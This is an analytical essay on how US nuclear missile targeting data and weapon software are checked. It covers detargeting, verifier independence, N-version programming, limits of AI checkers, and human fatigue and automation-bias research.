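Both sides could undo the change almost at once, because they had altered only stored data, not the missiles, warheads or war plans. FAS gives the time needed as "seconds to minutes". In January 1995 Igor Sergeyev, the head of Russia's missile forces, told CBS that he could retarget and launch most of his missiles "in a matter of minutes" (*Russian nuclear missile de-targeting and the presidential narrative*, testimony to the House of Representatives, 1997).

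The Moscow Times' *Strategic Detargeting a Very Small Comfort* differed on the American side and predicted that retargeting the Minuteman force would take a while. FAS's estimate fits the history better for a single missile, because Command Data Buffer had been in service for years by then and a crew could select among several sets of target data stored in a Minuteman in seconds.

The Moscow Times noted that no outsiders had been allowed to confirm the new settings. Inspections would have been hard to arrange because neither government would want the other to read its missiles' computers, and an inspection's findings could be out of date minutes later. The newspaper still judged that the pledge made an accidental nuclear war less likely. That seems right, provided the missile still holds the harmless settings when the accident happens. But leaders would have the strongest reason to restore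 the wartime targets in a crisis, when accidents are perhaps most likely.

In May 1997, Yeltsin announced in Paris that Russia would remove the "warheads" from missiles aimed at NATO countries. His aides quickly explained that he meant only that Russia would stop targeting those countries, according to the Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) 'Detargeting' Pledge* (1997). Removing warheads would have taken far longer to reverse than changing the targeting.

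### What people still do

The guidance computer in the first Minuteman, which entered service in 1962, could do at most 12,800 additions per second. No human could have kept up with it, and people have never been part of the calculation in flight. On the ground, Command Data Buffer had automated the trajectory calculation by the 1970s.

Air Force Global Strike Command's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile (ICBM) Software Procedures* (2026) describes how the work is currently divided. A program simulates the missile's flight and produces a set of numbers, specific to one launcher and one target, that the missile's software uses after launch. The program's inputs come from a message, stored data or an officer at a keyboard. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's mapping agency, supplies precise launcher positions and gravity data, and military climatologists supply average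 winds and air densities. The 625th Strategic Operations Squadron generates targeting data and is also responsible for verifying it.

The people involved are responsible for the inputs. Their superiors approve the software and data for use, which is separate from the president's authority to order a launch. It makes sense to have people check the inputs, because they can help a great deal by noticing a wrong coordinate but add nothing by repeating the arithmetic.

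An officer would be unlikely to notice this from the program's output, since the numbers it sends to the missile are not recognizable as a location. The officer has to check the coordinates before the calculation, or have a program work backward from the finished data to a point on the ground and compare that point with the approved one.

As on ships, targeting data that arrive by message can pass into the console's computer without anyone retyping them. Stored defaults also reduce how much an officer has to type, though people may stop looking at values that are nearly always right.

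Crews have had many chances to make mistakes. Nuclear Companion reports that one missile wing in Wyoming had to retarget up to 22 missiles a month as part of maintaining their guidance systems and reassigning their targets to other missiles.

### One mistyped digit

Suppose the approved aimpoint lies at latitude 50 degrees 10 minutes north, and an officer types 50 degrees 11 minutes. A minute of latitude, or arcminute, is a sixtieth of a degree. The distance around the Earth through the poles is about 40,000 kilometers, and a full circle contains 21,600 arcminutes, so one arcminute is about 1.85 kilometers. The point has moved north by that distance, roughly nine times the accuracy that Shirriff gives for the missile. (The same slip in longitude would move it about 1.2 kilometers at this latitude, because lines of longitude converge toward the poles.)

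If an operator mistypes the target's latitude, correct software will calculate an accurate path to the wrong place. A range check will not catch the error if the missile can reach the mistyped point as easily as the intended one. A second trajectory program, written by different engineers, will give the same result if it receives the same latitude. Better gyroscopes would not help either, since they would only bring the warhead closer to the mistyped point.

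A larger mistake would be easier to catch. If the officer typed 5 degrees instead of 50, the point would move about 5,000 kilometers, and the program might reject it as out of range.

A second officer can catch a mistyped latitude by comparing it with the approved plan, and a simple program can do the same by subtracting one number from the other. Either check works only if the approved number reaches the checker by a separate route. If the first officer copies a wrong figure from a faulty worksheet and the second officer checks it against the same worksheet, neither will notice the error.

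### What machine learning could add

Machine learning would do little to improve the trajectory calculation. Engineers sometimes train a neural network to imitate a slow simulation because the imitation runs faster. But computers in the 1970s could already calculate a missile's trajectory in minutes, so there isn't much time to save.

A neural network with fixed weights would give the same answer every time for the same inputs, but that answer would be an approximation. Engineers can test the network on thousands of targets and still miss a set of inputs for which it is wrong. With conventional software, they can check the equations as well as the results. Replacing a program that solves known equations with a network that approximates the solutions would add a source of error for almost no benefit.

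A language model would be an especially poor choice, even for copying coordinates from a document into a form, because it could change a digit and the result would look just as plausible.

Machine learning could help more where the physics is known but the inputs are uncertain, as with winds or slow sensor drift. Developers could train a model on test flights to predict the remaining error and correct for it. Schlesinger's objection applies here too, because a model trained on flights across the Pacific could learn corrections specific to that route, and no one can fly test missiles over the pole toward Russia to check whether they work there.

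Weather forecasts are a somewhat better prospect. The Air Force instruction describes using annual averages for wind and air density, and a machine-learning forecast might be closer to conditions on the day. Conventional software could still calculate the trajectory. However, the data would need frequent revision, and each revision would need checking. It is hard to judge from public information whether the gain in accuracy would justify the extra work.

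Maintenance looks more promising. Payne describes a team at Malmstrom Air Force Base that combines data from weapon tests to decide which repairs to do first. A model could search similar records for signs that a gyroscope is beginning to fail. A false alarm would waste some of the technicians' time, and the ordinary tests might still find a fault that the model missed.

Machine learning could also help check the inputs by flagging an aimpoint whose satellite image doesn't match its description, such as an "airfield" in the middle of a forest. It would be less reliable for the mistyped latitude, because a point 1.85 kilometers away may look plausible, whereas subtracting the entered coordinate from a trusted one will always show the difference. Image checks are worth their false alarms mainly when no trusted coordinate is available.

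## Checking the software and the target data

Comparing two coordinates can expose a typing error, but it can't show whether the program that uses them works. The Department of the Air Force's manual *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020, amended August 2022) is the main public account of how the United States checks such programs. It applies to Air Force missiles and aircraft, not to the Navy's submarines.

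### What counts as safe

The Defense Department requires the services to certify software, along with people, equipment and procedures, before using it with nuclear weapons, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Air Force's Nuclear Design Certification* (2024). The Air Force manual builds on four departmental standards: weapons must not produce a nuclear explosion in an accident, they must not be deliberately armed or launched without proper orders, they must not be armed or launched by mistake, and they must be secure.

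None of these standards covers the choice of target. A missile launched on a valid order could destroy a hospital because of a bad database entry and still meet all four.

The Air Force protects targeting data once they are inside a weapon system. It treats them as a "critical signal", its term for an action or message that helps ready a weapon for use or make it safe again. If a fault may have corrupted the target's location, the software must prevent the weapon from arming. But the software can protect only the location that someone entered. The manual exempts aircraft mission-planning software from safety certification because the operator establishes "human intent" by entering the targeting data. The exemption relies heavily on this step, even though the operator may know only that the numbers entered match those on a sheet.

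A Department of the Air Force (2026) policy directive commits the department to maintaining the "surety" of its weapons from storage to delivery on the target. However, a weapon can be delivered to its assigned target even if that target is the wrong one.

### How the Air Force checks a program

The developer tests small units of code first, then tests them in combination, including with abnormal inputs. After any change, the developer must repeat the complete testing process on the altered code.

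A separate verification organization turns the general safety standards into objectives, and the objectives into detailed, testable requirements. Its engineers must read the source code as well as the documentation. They run the final checks on the same kind of hardware as the weapon system, or on an equivalent simulation. At the end they rebuild the program from its source code and compare the result, bit for bit, with what the developer delivered. This would expose a developer who submitted one program for review and delivered another.

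The Air Force Safety Center decides which of three checks a program needs.

| Check | What it can find | Who performs it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Safety Regression Testing | Harm that an update has done to functions already certified | The developer, or an organization that the program office picks |
| Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation | Failures to meet the safety requirements, on the assumption that they are accidental | An organization independent of the developer |
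| Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis | The same failures, plus sabotage and any unintended action that could violate nuclear safety | An independent organization, which also guards its own work against sabotage |

Components that carry targeting data within a missile or aircraft undergo the technical evaluation, while software that can start, alter or validate a critical signal undergoes the cross-check. Both are forms of independent verification and validation. A certification standard reproduced by eMilSpec allows either the cross-check or ordinary independent verification for nuclear-critical software. Contractors do some of this work. Northrop Grumman won a $99.1 million contract for the Minuteman III that included the cross-check, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Northrop to Test USAF Hardware, Software for Nuclear Safety Compliance*.

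The cross-check is difficult because much of it concerns things that must never happen. Analytic Design Laboratories, a company that proposed software tools for the job, gives the example of a missile that must not launch without authorization codes. A tester can easily confirm that the missile launches with the codes, but it is much harder to show that it can never launch without them, because another attempt might succeed even after many have failed.

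Testing is a weak guarantee even for ordinary functions. A program that gives a wrong answer on one input in 1,000 will pass 200 random tests about 82 percent of the time. If a program passes a million random tests, we can be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate is below about three in a million, and only for inputs like those in the tests. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* concludes that statistical testing cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* applies the point to nuclear software and argues that no one can check every combination of states it could produce. The Air Force still considers running a program more likely to reveal odd behavior than reading it, so its checkers run the software as well as read it.

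### Why the checkers work for someone else

A programmer who misread a requirement while writing the code will probably misread it again while testing. A checking team whose budget depends on the developer also has a reason to find fewer errors. The Air Force therefore requires the checkers to be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer.

The developer and the checkers cannot belong to the same company. If both are government offices, they cannot share a manager below the head of a major command or agency. Someone who leaves the checking team cannot join the developer's team on the same program for at least three years. The checkers keep their methods secret from the developer, and when they report a fault, they leave out anything that would reveal which test found it. The manual gives no reason for this secrecy, but a developer who knew the tests could repair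 the software just enough to pass them. Reports of suspected sabotage go directly to the Safety Center.

Both sides are still supposed to use the same compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions for the machine. The checkers acquire their own copy, which protects them if someone has tampered with the developer's. But both copies contain the same bugs, so a bit-for-bit comparison would miss any errors those bugs introduce. Tests on the real hardware would have to catch them.

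The independence rules led to a dispute over the F-35A fighter. In October 2021, the head of weapons safety at the Safety Center wrote that the program office had not met some of the requirements. The checkers had used the main contractor's laboratory, staff and software because the Air Force had no equivalents. The Safety Center accepted the work in July 2022, and the Department of Defense Inspector General later concluded that the checkers had stayed independent. The Safety Center's weapons division still disagreed in comments attached to the report.

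The rules never defined the three kinds of independence, so the two offices had little basis for settling the argument. Contracts and organization charts can show who pays and manages a team, but technical independence is harder to show if the team can't run the software without the developer's help.

As amended in 2022, the manual lets the two sides share test facilities, but not at the same time. The Air Force promised clearer rules by April 2025. It was still rewriting the manual that June, with publication expected later in the year, according to Segura's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (U.S. Air Force, 2025). The same article reports that more than 80 specialists, including some from industry, attended the three-day rewriting session. The 2022 text still appears to be the latest public version.

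### Correct software, wrong target

Certifying the software and protecting the data from tampering don't correct a coordinate that was wrong from the start. A digital signature can show that a coordinate hasn't changed since someone signed it, but not that it was correct.

Different checks catch different errors:

| Check | Fault in the trajectory program | Mistyped coordinate | Outdated target record |
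|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculation by a second program | Yes, unless both programs share the fault | No | No |
| Range and consistency tests | Sometimes | Only if the error is large or contradicts other data | Rarely |
| Second person compares the entry with the approved plan | No | Yes, if the plan arrives by a separate route | No |
| Comparison with recent imagery | No | If the wrong point looks wrong | If the change is visible from above |
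| Test flight | Some faults | No | No |

Only the comparison with imagery has much chance of finding an outdated record, because it is the only check against the target itself. It can still fail, since a building's use can change without any difference visible from above. A person with local knowledge might do better, as in the Belgrade strike.

Range and consistency tests are the cheapest, and the Air Force requires its software to warn operators about improper entries.

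Test flights exercise the missile, its guidance and its software together, which no desk check can do. But a test missile carries data for a test target, so its flight can't reveal a wrong wartime coordinate. Crews also practice launches electronically, without firing missiles. Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* describes simulated Minuteman launches twice a year, and warns that the military's methods may overstate how reliable its command systems would be in wartime. The performance figures are secret, so outsiders can't tell by how much.

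### The arithmetic of two checkers

How much a second check adds depends on how far the two checkers' misses overlap:

- Share of errors that get past both = share that the first misses × share of those that the second also misses.

Suppose a database contains 1,000 wrong entries and each of two checkers misses 10 percent of them. The first lets 100 through. If the second checker's misses are independent of the first's, it misses 10 of those 100, so 1 percent of the original errors remain. If their misses are correlated and the second misses half of those 100, 50 remain, or 5 percent.

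The second checker's own miss rate would be the same in both cases. In the 5 percent case, it misses 50 of the 100 entries that the first checker missed and 50 of the 900 that the first checker caught, for a total of 100 in 1,000. Someone who measured the two checkers separately would find that each misses 10 percent and might wrongly conclude that only 1 percent get past both. To find the real figure, managers would have to plant known errors and count how many both checkers miss.

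A less accurate second checker can therefore be the better choice. If it misses 30 percent of errors, but does so independently of the first checker, it would leave 30 wrong entries in the database instead of 50.

Besides working from the same report, two checkers may use the same software or have learned the job from the same instructor. The second may also see the first checker's answer before forming their own, but this is easy to prevent.

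### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Some engineers have tried to make software failures independent through N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the system takes a majority vote of the results. If three versions fail independently, a two-out-of-three vote should be far more reliable than any one of them.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program for a hypothetical missile defense system. Each version read simulated radar data, determined whether the object was a threat and signaled whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone from the same specification, and each program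 had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran every version on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

The programs were very good individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1 percent of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened about 127 times.

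The overlap varied widely between pairs. One program from Virginia failed 323 times, and one program from Irvine failed in all of those cases, although less than one joint failure would be expected by chance. Another pair failed together 15 times, close to the 11 expected by chance. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the programs' individual failure rates.

The researchers counted a program as failing a case if any of its 241 results was wrong. Two versions could therefore fail the same case with different wrong answers, so comparing them might still have exposed some of the joint failures.

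Several of the shared mistakes involved geometry. More than one programmer tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a straight line. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct with unlimited precision but can go wrong when a computer rounds. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification had caused either mistake. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the shared mistakes.

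The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their studies. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked it, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misrepresenting the work. Knight and Leveson had concluded only that multiple versions may improve reliability less than they would if they failed independently, not that they are useless.

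Using multiple versions of a program also requires a safe way to respond when they disagree. In Swedish railway software that Knight and Leveson cite, a mismatch between two programs turned the signals red. Staff who prepare targeting data in peacetime can similarly hold the data back until they find the cause of a mismatch.

### AI as another checker

Cost was long the main obstacle to N-version programming. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with it again because language models can write programs cheaply. 27 programs from one language model will probably share more mistakes than the 27 written by students at two universities did. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with several models, but they would need a new problem because the 1986 specification is public and may be in the models' training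 data.

A language model can also review code that people wrote. It could read the whole program after every change and list suspected faults for an engineer to examine. Finding a real fault could be well worth the time the engineer spends checking false alarms. The danger is that engineers will treat a review with no warnings as evidence that the code is sound before anyone has measured how many faults the model misses.

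The Air Force may already have the material for such a measurement, because its checkers must write a report on every error they find. It could give a model the uncorrected versions of old programs and count how many of the known faults the model finds. The most useful faults to count would be those that the human checkers missed and that were discovered only later, since they would show whether the model adds anything to the human check. There seem to be no public results of this kind for nuclear software. Good results on ordinary commercial code wouldn't be enough, because the cross-check also looks for sabotage, and a saboteur might first test the hidden code against the same model.

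#### Formal proof

A formal proof is a mathematical argument that a program meets a precisely stated requirement for every possible input. It suits requirements such as "no launch without authorization codes", where testing cannot cover every case.

Such proofs are long and tedious to write, so AI help is attractive. A language model can propose the steps, and a small rule-based program called a proof checker can confirm that each one follows from earlier ones. Engineers need to trust only the proof checker, because it will reject any step from the model that doesn't follow. Of the possible uses of AI in checking, this one has the best safeguard against the AI's mistakes.

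But the proof only shows that the software meets the written requirement under the stated assumptions. Given a correct definition of a straight line, a proof would have caught the students' forgotten 180-degree case. It would have missed the cosine mistake if it assumed unlimited precision, because the calculation is correct under that assumption. A proof about the source code also doesn't cover a faulty compiler or broken hardware. People would still have to check that the formal requirement matches what they mean, especially if a language model had drafted it.

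A proof about the program cannot establish that a building is still an army barracks, because that is a fact about the world.

#### Searching the target database

Besides comparing descriptions with images, machine learning could look for records that don't fit the rest of the data. A naval base 300 kilometers from the sea would stand out, and so might two records that give the same building different names.

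Suppose a database has 50,000 records and 500 are wrong (these numbers are invented). If a program flags 80 percent of the wrong records and 5 percent of the right ones, it will raise 2,875 flags, only 400 of them for real errors. That ratio would be terrible if people had ninety seconds to assess a warning, but analysts with months to check the database would review 2,875 records instead of 50,000. The problem is the 100 wrong records the program misses, particularly if analysts stop reviewing records without a flag.

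A record can also be wrong and look normal. The entry for the school in Minab described a military site, as thousands of others presumably do, so a program that looked only for unusual records might well have passed it. A simpler check would flag any record that nobody has compared with an image in the past two years. This would need no machine learning and would probably catch more errors of this kind, provided that planners can't use a flagged record until someone clears it.

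### Can an AI check its own work?

Suppose an AI tool proposes a target's location from images and intelligence reports, and a second copy of the tool checks it. If the second copy uses the same reports, whatever misled the first will probably mislead it too. Newer images would help if the problem was an outdated report, but if the model tends to mistake a certain kind of school for a barracks, it could make the same mistake with the new images.

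A model from another company would be more independent, though perhaps not by much. AI companies train their models on a lot of the same public text and pictures, so their models may share blind spots.

The Air Force wrote its independence rules with people and companies in mind. A developer and a verification team could each license the same language model and still satisfy the rules on ownership, budgets and staff. If the developer used the model to write code and the verification team used it to review that code, the same weakness in the model could both cause an error and lead the review to miss it. The Air Force could partly close this gap by requiring each side to declare which models it uses.

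A simple comparison program is a better second checker for typed coordinates than the AI that entered them. To check a building's identity, planners should probably use an analyst who has a separate source and hasn't seen the AI's answer. If planners still want an AI to review its own entries, they should test it by planting the kinds of mistakes it makes, because planting random typing errors would make the review look better than it is.

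## Fatigue, boredom and trust in machines among human checkers

An officer may miss a wrong coordinate because they are short of sleep, bored after a long and uneventful watch, used to signing without looking, or too willing to believe the computer. Each cause needs a different remedy. More sleep, for example, won't help someone who signs the form without reading it.

Nearly all the good measurements of fatigue, boredom and trust in machines come from hospitals, cockpits and laboratories. They can show that a problem is real, but not how often missile officers make errors.

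### Sleep loss

In *Fatigue, alcohol and performance impairment*, Dawson and Reid (1997) found that moderate fatigue impaired people's performance more than an illegal level of alcohol did.

A later Australian experiment tested 39 transport workers and soldiers during 28 hours without sleep, and again after measured doses of alcohol. After 17 to 19 hours awake, they responded up to 50 percent more slowly on some tests than at a blood alcohol level of 0.05 percent. soon.works' *Is 17 Hours Awake Really Like Being Legally Drunk?* warns against concluding that a tired person is as dangerous as a drunk one. It points out that the samples were small and that 0.05 percent is the driving limit in Australia but below the general limit in the United States.

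Sleeping slightly too little for weeks is more common than staying up all night every week. In *The cumulative cost of additional wakefulness*, Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues (2003) studied the effects of sleep loss in 48 healthy adults. Some spent four, six or eight hours in bed each night for 14 nights, and others went three nights without sleep. Performance in the four-hour and six-hour groups kept getting worse over the two weeks.

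The abstract reports that six hours or less of sleep a night produced deficits equal to "up to 2 nights" without sleep, a figure that people often apply to six-hour sleepers. According to soon.works' *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?*, the six-hour group reached only the level of one sleepless night, and the four-hour group reached the level of two on only two of the tasks.

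The participants' ratings of their own sleepiness are perhaps the more useful result for anyone who supervises checkers. These ratings rose at first, then hardly changed while performance continued to fall. An officer may sincerely believe he is fine when his performance has declined, so asking him isn't much of a safeguard.

Sleep loss is a stronger argument for changing the schedule in a warning center than in a planning office, because an officer on a warning watch can't stop when tired and finish in the morning, as an officer checking target data usually can.

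### Long watches and rare signals

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator could search for submarines before starting to miss them. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test in which a pointer moved one step each second around a blank dial. About 12 times in half an hour it took a double step, and the watcher had to press a key.

In results Mackworth published in 1948, watchers missed about 15 percent of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each of the next three half hours. This decline, called the vigilance decrement, set in far too quickly for sleep loss to explain. Sleep loss does make it worse. On a ten-minute reaction test, sleep-deprived people deteriorate faster than rested ones.

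Judi See and colleagues pooled 42 vigilance studies in 1995 and found that how much vigilance declined depended heavily on the task. Psychologists also disagree about what declines. Watchers may become worse at telling a signal from the background, or they may become more reluctant to report one after a long uneventful stretch. A better display could help with the first problem but might do little about the second.

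People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they haven't been watching for long. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered images, a task resembling baggage screening. The volunteers missed about 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but about 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did, because they had got used to answering no.

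Warning crews watch for an attack that has never come, although they do detect missile tests and space launches. People who check target data are in a similar position if nearly every record they see is correct, but they can take breaks and work in short sessions.

### The second signature

For decades, hospitals have required two nurses to check certain drugs. The best study of this practice is *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li, Raban et al., 2021). Observers followed 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

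Hospital rules required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. A second nurse took part almost every time, but only 36 of those checks (1 percent) were independent. In 92.5 percent, the first nurse gave the second information that could influence the answer, which the researchers call a primed check. For example, a nurse might hold up a syringe and ask a colleague to confirm that it contains five milliliters.

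Among doses that required a double check, those that received one were not significantly less likely to contain an error. Their odds of an error were 11 percent lower, but the margin of uncertainty ran from 35 percent lower to 21 percent higher. Only 36 of the checks were independent, too few to show whether independent checking works. The study instead tested how the hospital's rule operated in practice, where each check took an average of 6.4 minutes.

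The result was better when nurses chose to double-check a dose that didn't require it, with 29 percent lower odds of an error. Perhaps a nurse who asks for help has a specific doubt, and the colleague looks harder because of it. Or perhaps more careful nurses ask more often and would have made fewer errors anyway.

The observers worked between seven in the morning and ten at night, so night shifts can't explain the failure of the required checks. The nurses' explanations in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, have more to do with time and repetition. The researchers called the second checks "performative at best". One nurse said of a dose that hadn't changed in three shifts, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today", and asked why she should repeat the whole process.

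She was probably right about the dose. But an analyst could reason the same way about a target record that passed last year's review, even though the building may have become a school since then.

Staff may also disagree about what they are signing for. *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration*, a study of 16 English hospital trusts, describes one trust whose policy was intended to make the second person confirm the patient, the drug and the pump settings. Nurses there thought the signature covered only the contents of the bag or syringe. Two conscientious people can therefore both sign without checking the pump settings.

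Even people who know they are being tested may skip most of a checking procedure. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff worked through a simulated drug administration that contained deliberate errors. The typical participant found or avoided six of eight problems but performed only one of the seven steps in the double check.

Some evidence points the other way. *Medical error in neonatal units* surveyed 89 Italian units. Those that double-checked the preparation of only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors as those that double-checked every drug. But units with no such check did not differ clearly from the units that checked everything, which is hard to explain if the checks were preventing the errors. Units that had already had trouble with high-risk drugs may have introduced checks for them. The errors were also self-reported, and more careful units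 may notice more of them.

*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to say that double checks are more effective than single checks, partly because most studies did not establish whether the checks were independent. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* recommends making the checks independent by having the second nurse work from the original order and see the first nurse's check only after finishing.

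A nuclear unit has stricter discipline than a children's ward. That discipline can guarantee that two people sign, but the second person may still sign without checking.

### Trusting the computer

*Automation*, a report for NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, describes the classic experiment on automation bias. Eighty students flew a simple simulated aircraft. They followed a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when they passed points on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red zone. Half also had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do.

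The researchers told the students who had the aid that it could be wrong but that the gauges and other instruments were always right. In 100 events, the aid failed to give a needed alert six times and gave a wrong instruction six times.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events that the aid failed to announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Correct, of the 88 events that the aid handled properly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
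| Correct, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 percent of the same events. Psychologists call these omission errors. Students with the aid also made commission errors: they followed its wrong instructions 65 percent of the time, and all but one student did so at least once.

Nevertheless, the students with the aid did better overall, so an employer who cared only about the total score should have bought it. The aid might not be worth buying if the events it misses matter most, as they would for a person whose job is to catch its errors.

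The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing about 82 percent when it was right 94 percent of the time. They relied on it anyway, so telling people that a machine makes mistakes may not be enough to make them look at the gauges.

Professional pilots did something similar in a more realistic simulator. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), a warning system falsely announced an engine fire on a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine, though they later said on a questionnaire that the message alone would not justify doing so.

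Adding a second person doesn't necessarily prevent errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss unannounced events and to follow wrong instructions. If both people look at the same computer first, its message can prime them, much as one nurse can prime another.

#### New studies with AI

More recent experiments tell participants that the machine is AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice said to come from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

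People with the least background in AI switched their answers after AI advice in about 20 percent of cases. The rate rose to 25 percent for those with a little more background, then fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as early overconfidence that fades with knowledge. But the measure includes switches from wrong answers to right ones, so a high rate isn't always bad.

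Participants were also poor at the task, identifying an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five in the practice rounds, little better than chance. They therefore had more reason to take advice than a trained imagery analyst would.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the earlier public sample who were of similar age and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9 percent.

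Those percentages understate the problem because the totals appear to include trials in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues separately analyzed only the trials with wrong advice, adjusting for age, sex, AI background and skill, and estimated 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

This result is encouraging, and it apparently comes from the first direct experiment on automation bias in a military group, but it doesn't show that West Point's training caused the difference. The cadets volunteered, took the test three years later than the public did, and were much better at the task, getting 77 percent correct in practice against the public's 52 percent. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and still found a gap, but they acknowledge they can't establish its cause.

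They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, but this figure looks doubtful. They describe counting only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, yet the cadets' total of 516 is almost exactly the number of easy trials with AI advice (236 cadets, five rounds each, 44 percent with AI). If all of those trials were counted, a cadet who answered correctly, got the same answer from the AI and kept it would count as having rejected good advice.

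Distrust of machines can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. In 2003, by contrast, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to an organizational habit of defaulting to the automated settings. An officer who doubts a computer can't know at the time whether the doubt is right, as Stanislav Petrov's was when he questioned a Soviet missile warning in 1983, or wrong, as it was on the Vincennes.

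In medicine, too, AI assistance can improve overall accuracy while introducing new errors. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for ligament tears in knee scans. AI raised their accuracy from 87.2 to 96.4 percent, but the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias. In another experiment, wrong AI suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms.

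None of these studies had people work daily for months with a tool that is nearly always right, as a nuclear planner would. They also mostly test commission errors. Kahn and colleagues' design couldn't measure omission errors, which may matter more when a program searches a target database for mistakes and usually finds none.

Shanahan (2026), in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, argued that the most advanced models increase the familiar risk of automation bias. A year earlier, he had pointed out that nuclear decision-makers may not know that AI has shaped what they are looking at. Checkers who don't know that a tool was used can't decide how far to trust it.

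### Missile crews

American missile officers have traditionally worked in pairs on 24-hour alerts in underground control centers, up to about eight times a month. One officer may sleep while the other keeps watch. The drive to a remote site can add several hours to the working day.

The alcohol comparison doesn't apply directly to a 24-hour alert, because crews get a rest period and aren't awake for the full 24 hours. Their interrupted sleep in a bunker is probably closer to Van Dongen and colleagues' restricted nights, except that the officers go home between alerts. The schedule gives good reason to suspect a fatigue problem but doesn't show how large it is, and there seems to be no public measurement of how crews' errors change with how much they have slept.

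The other public evidence is mostly about morale and management. In 2013, a missile wing at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota temporarily took 17 officers off launch duty after a poor inspection result, and a senior officer there complained of "rot" in the crew force. The same year, the Air Force admitted that launch officers had twice left a blast door open while one of the pair slept. Sleeping was allowed, but only with the door shut. The officers who left it open probably found this security rule inconvenient, and the incidents are weak evidence of whether they were too tired to work.

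The research organization RAND studied stress in the missile force between December 2012 and February 2013. The Associated Press obtained a draft and reported that launch officers scored an average of 4.4 on a seven-point burnout scale. They complained of being blamed for small mistakes and of superiors who interfered in their work. The court-martial rate in the missile force was more than twice that of the Air Force as a whole.

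RAND's burnout score came from only about a dozen launch officers, so it is an imprecise estimate for the whole force. Burnout is also different from sleepiness, because a well-rested person who thinks the job is pointless and expects punishment for any slip may still be burned out.

#### The exam scandal at Malmstrom

In January 2014 the Air Force announced that launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on a monthly proficiency exam. Investigators looking into possible drug offenses had found exam answers on officers' phones. More than 90 officers, about half of the base's launch crews, were soon implicated. Some had shared answers, and others had known and kept quiet.

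The passing mark was 90 percent, but officers said they felt they needed 100 because commanders used the scores to decide promotions. The Air Force retested its launch officers after it discovered the cheating, and most passed, which suggests that many of those who cheated could have passed honestly. Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James blamed a climate of undue stress and fear. In March the Air Force removed nine commanders at the base, and the wing commander resigned.

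This case is closer to the nurses' primed checks, and fatigue doesn't explain it. Commanders wanted the exam to reveal what officers didn't know, but they punished officers for revealing it, so the exam stopped serving its purpose. Reports of perfect scores went up the chain of command, where nobody could tell which officers had weaknesses. A record of target checks that shows no errors deserves the same suspicion.

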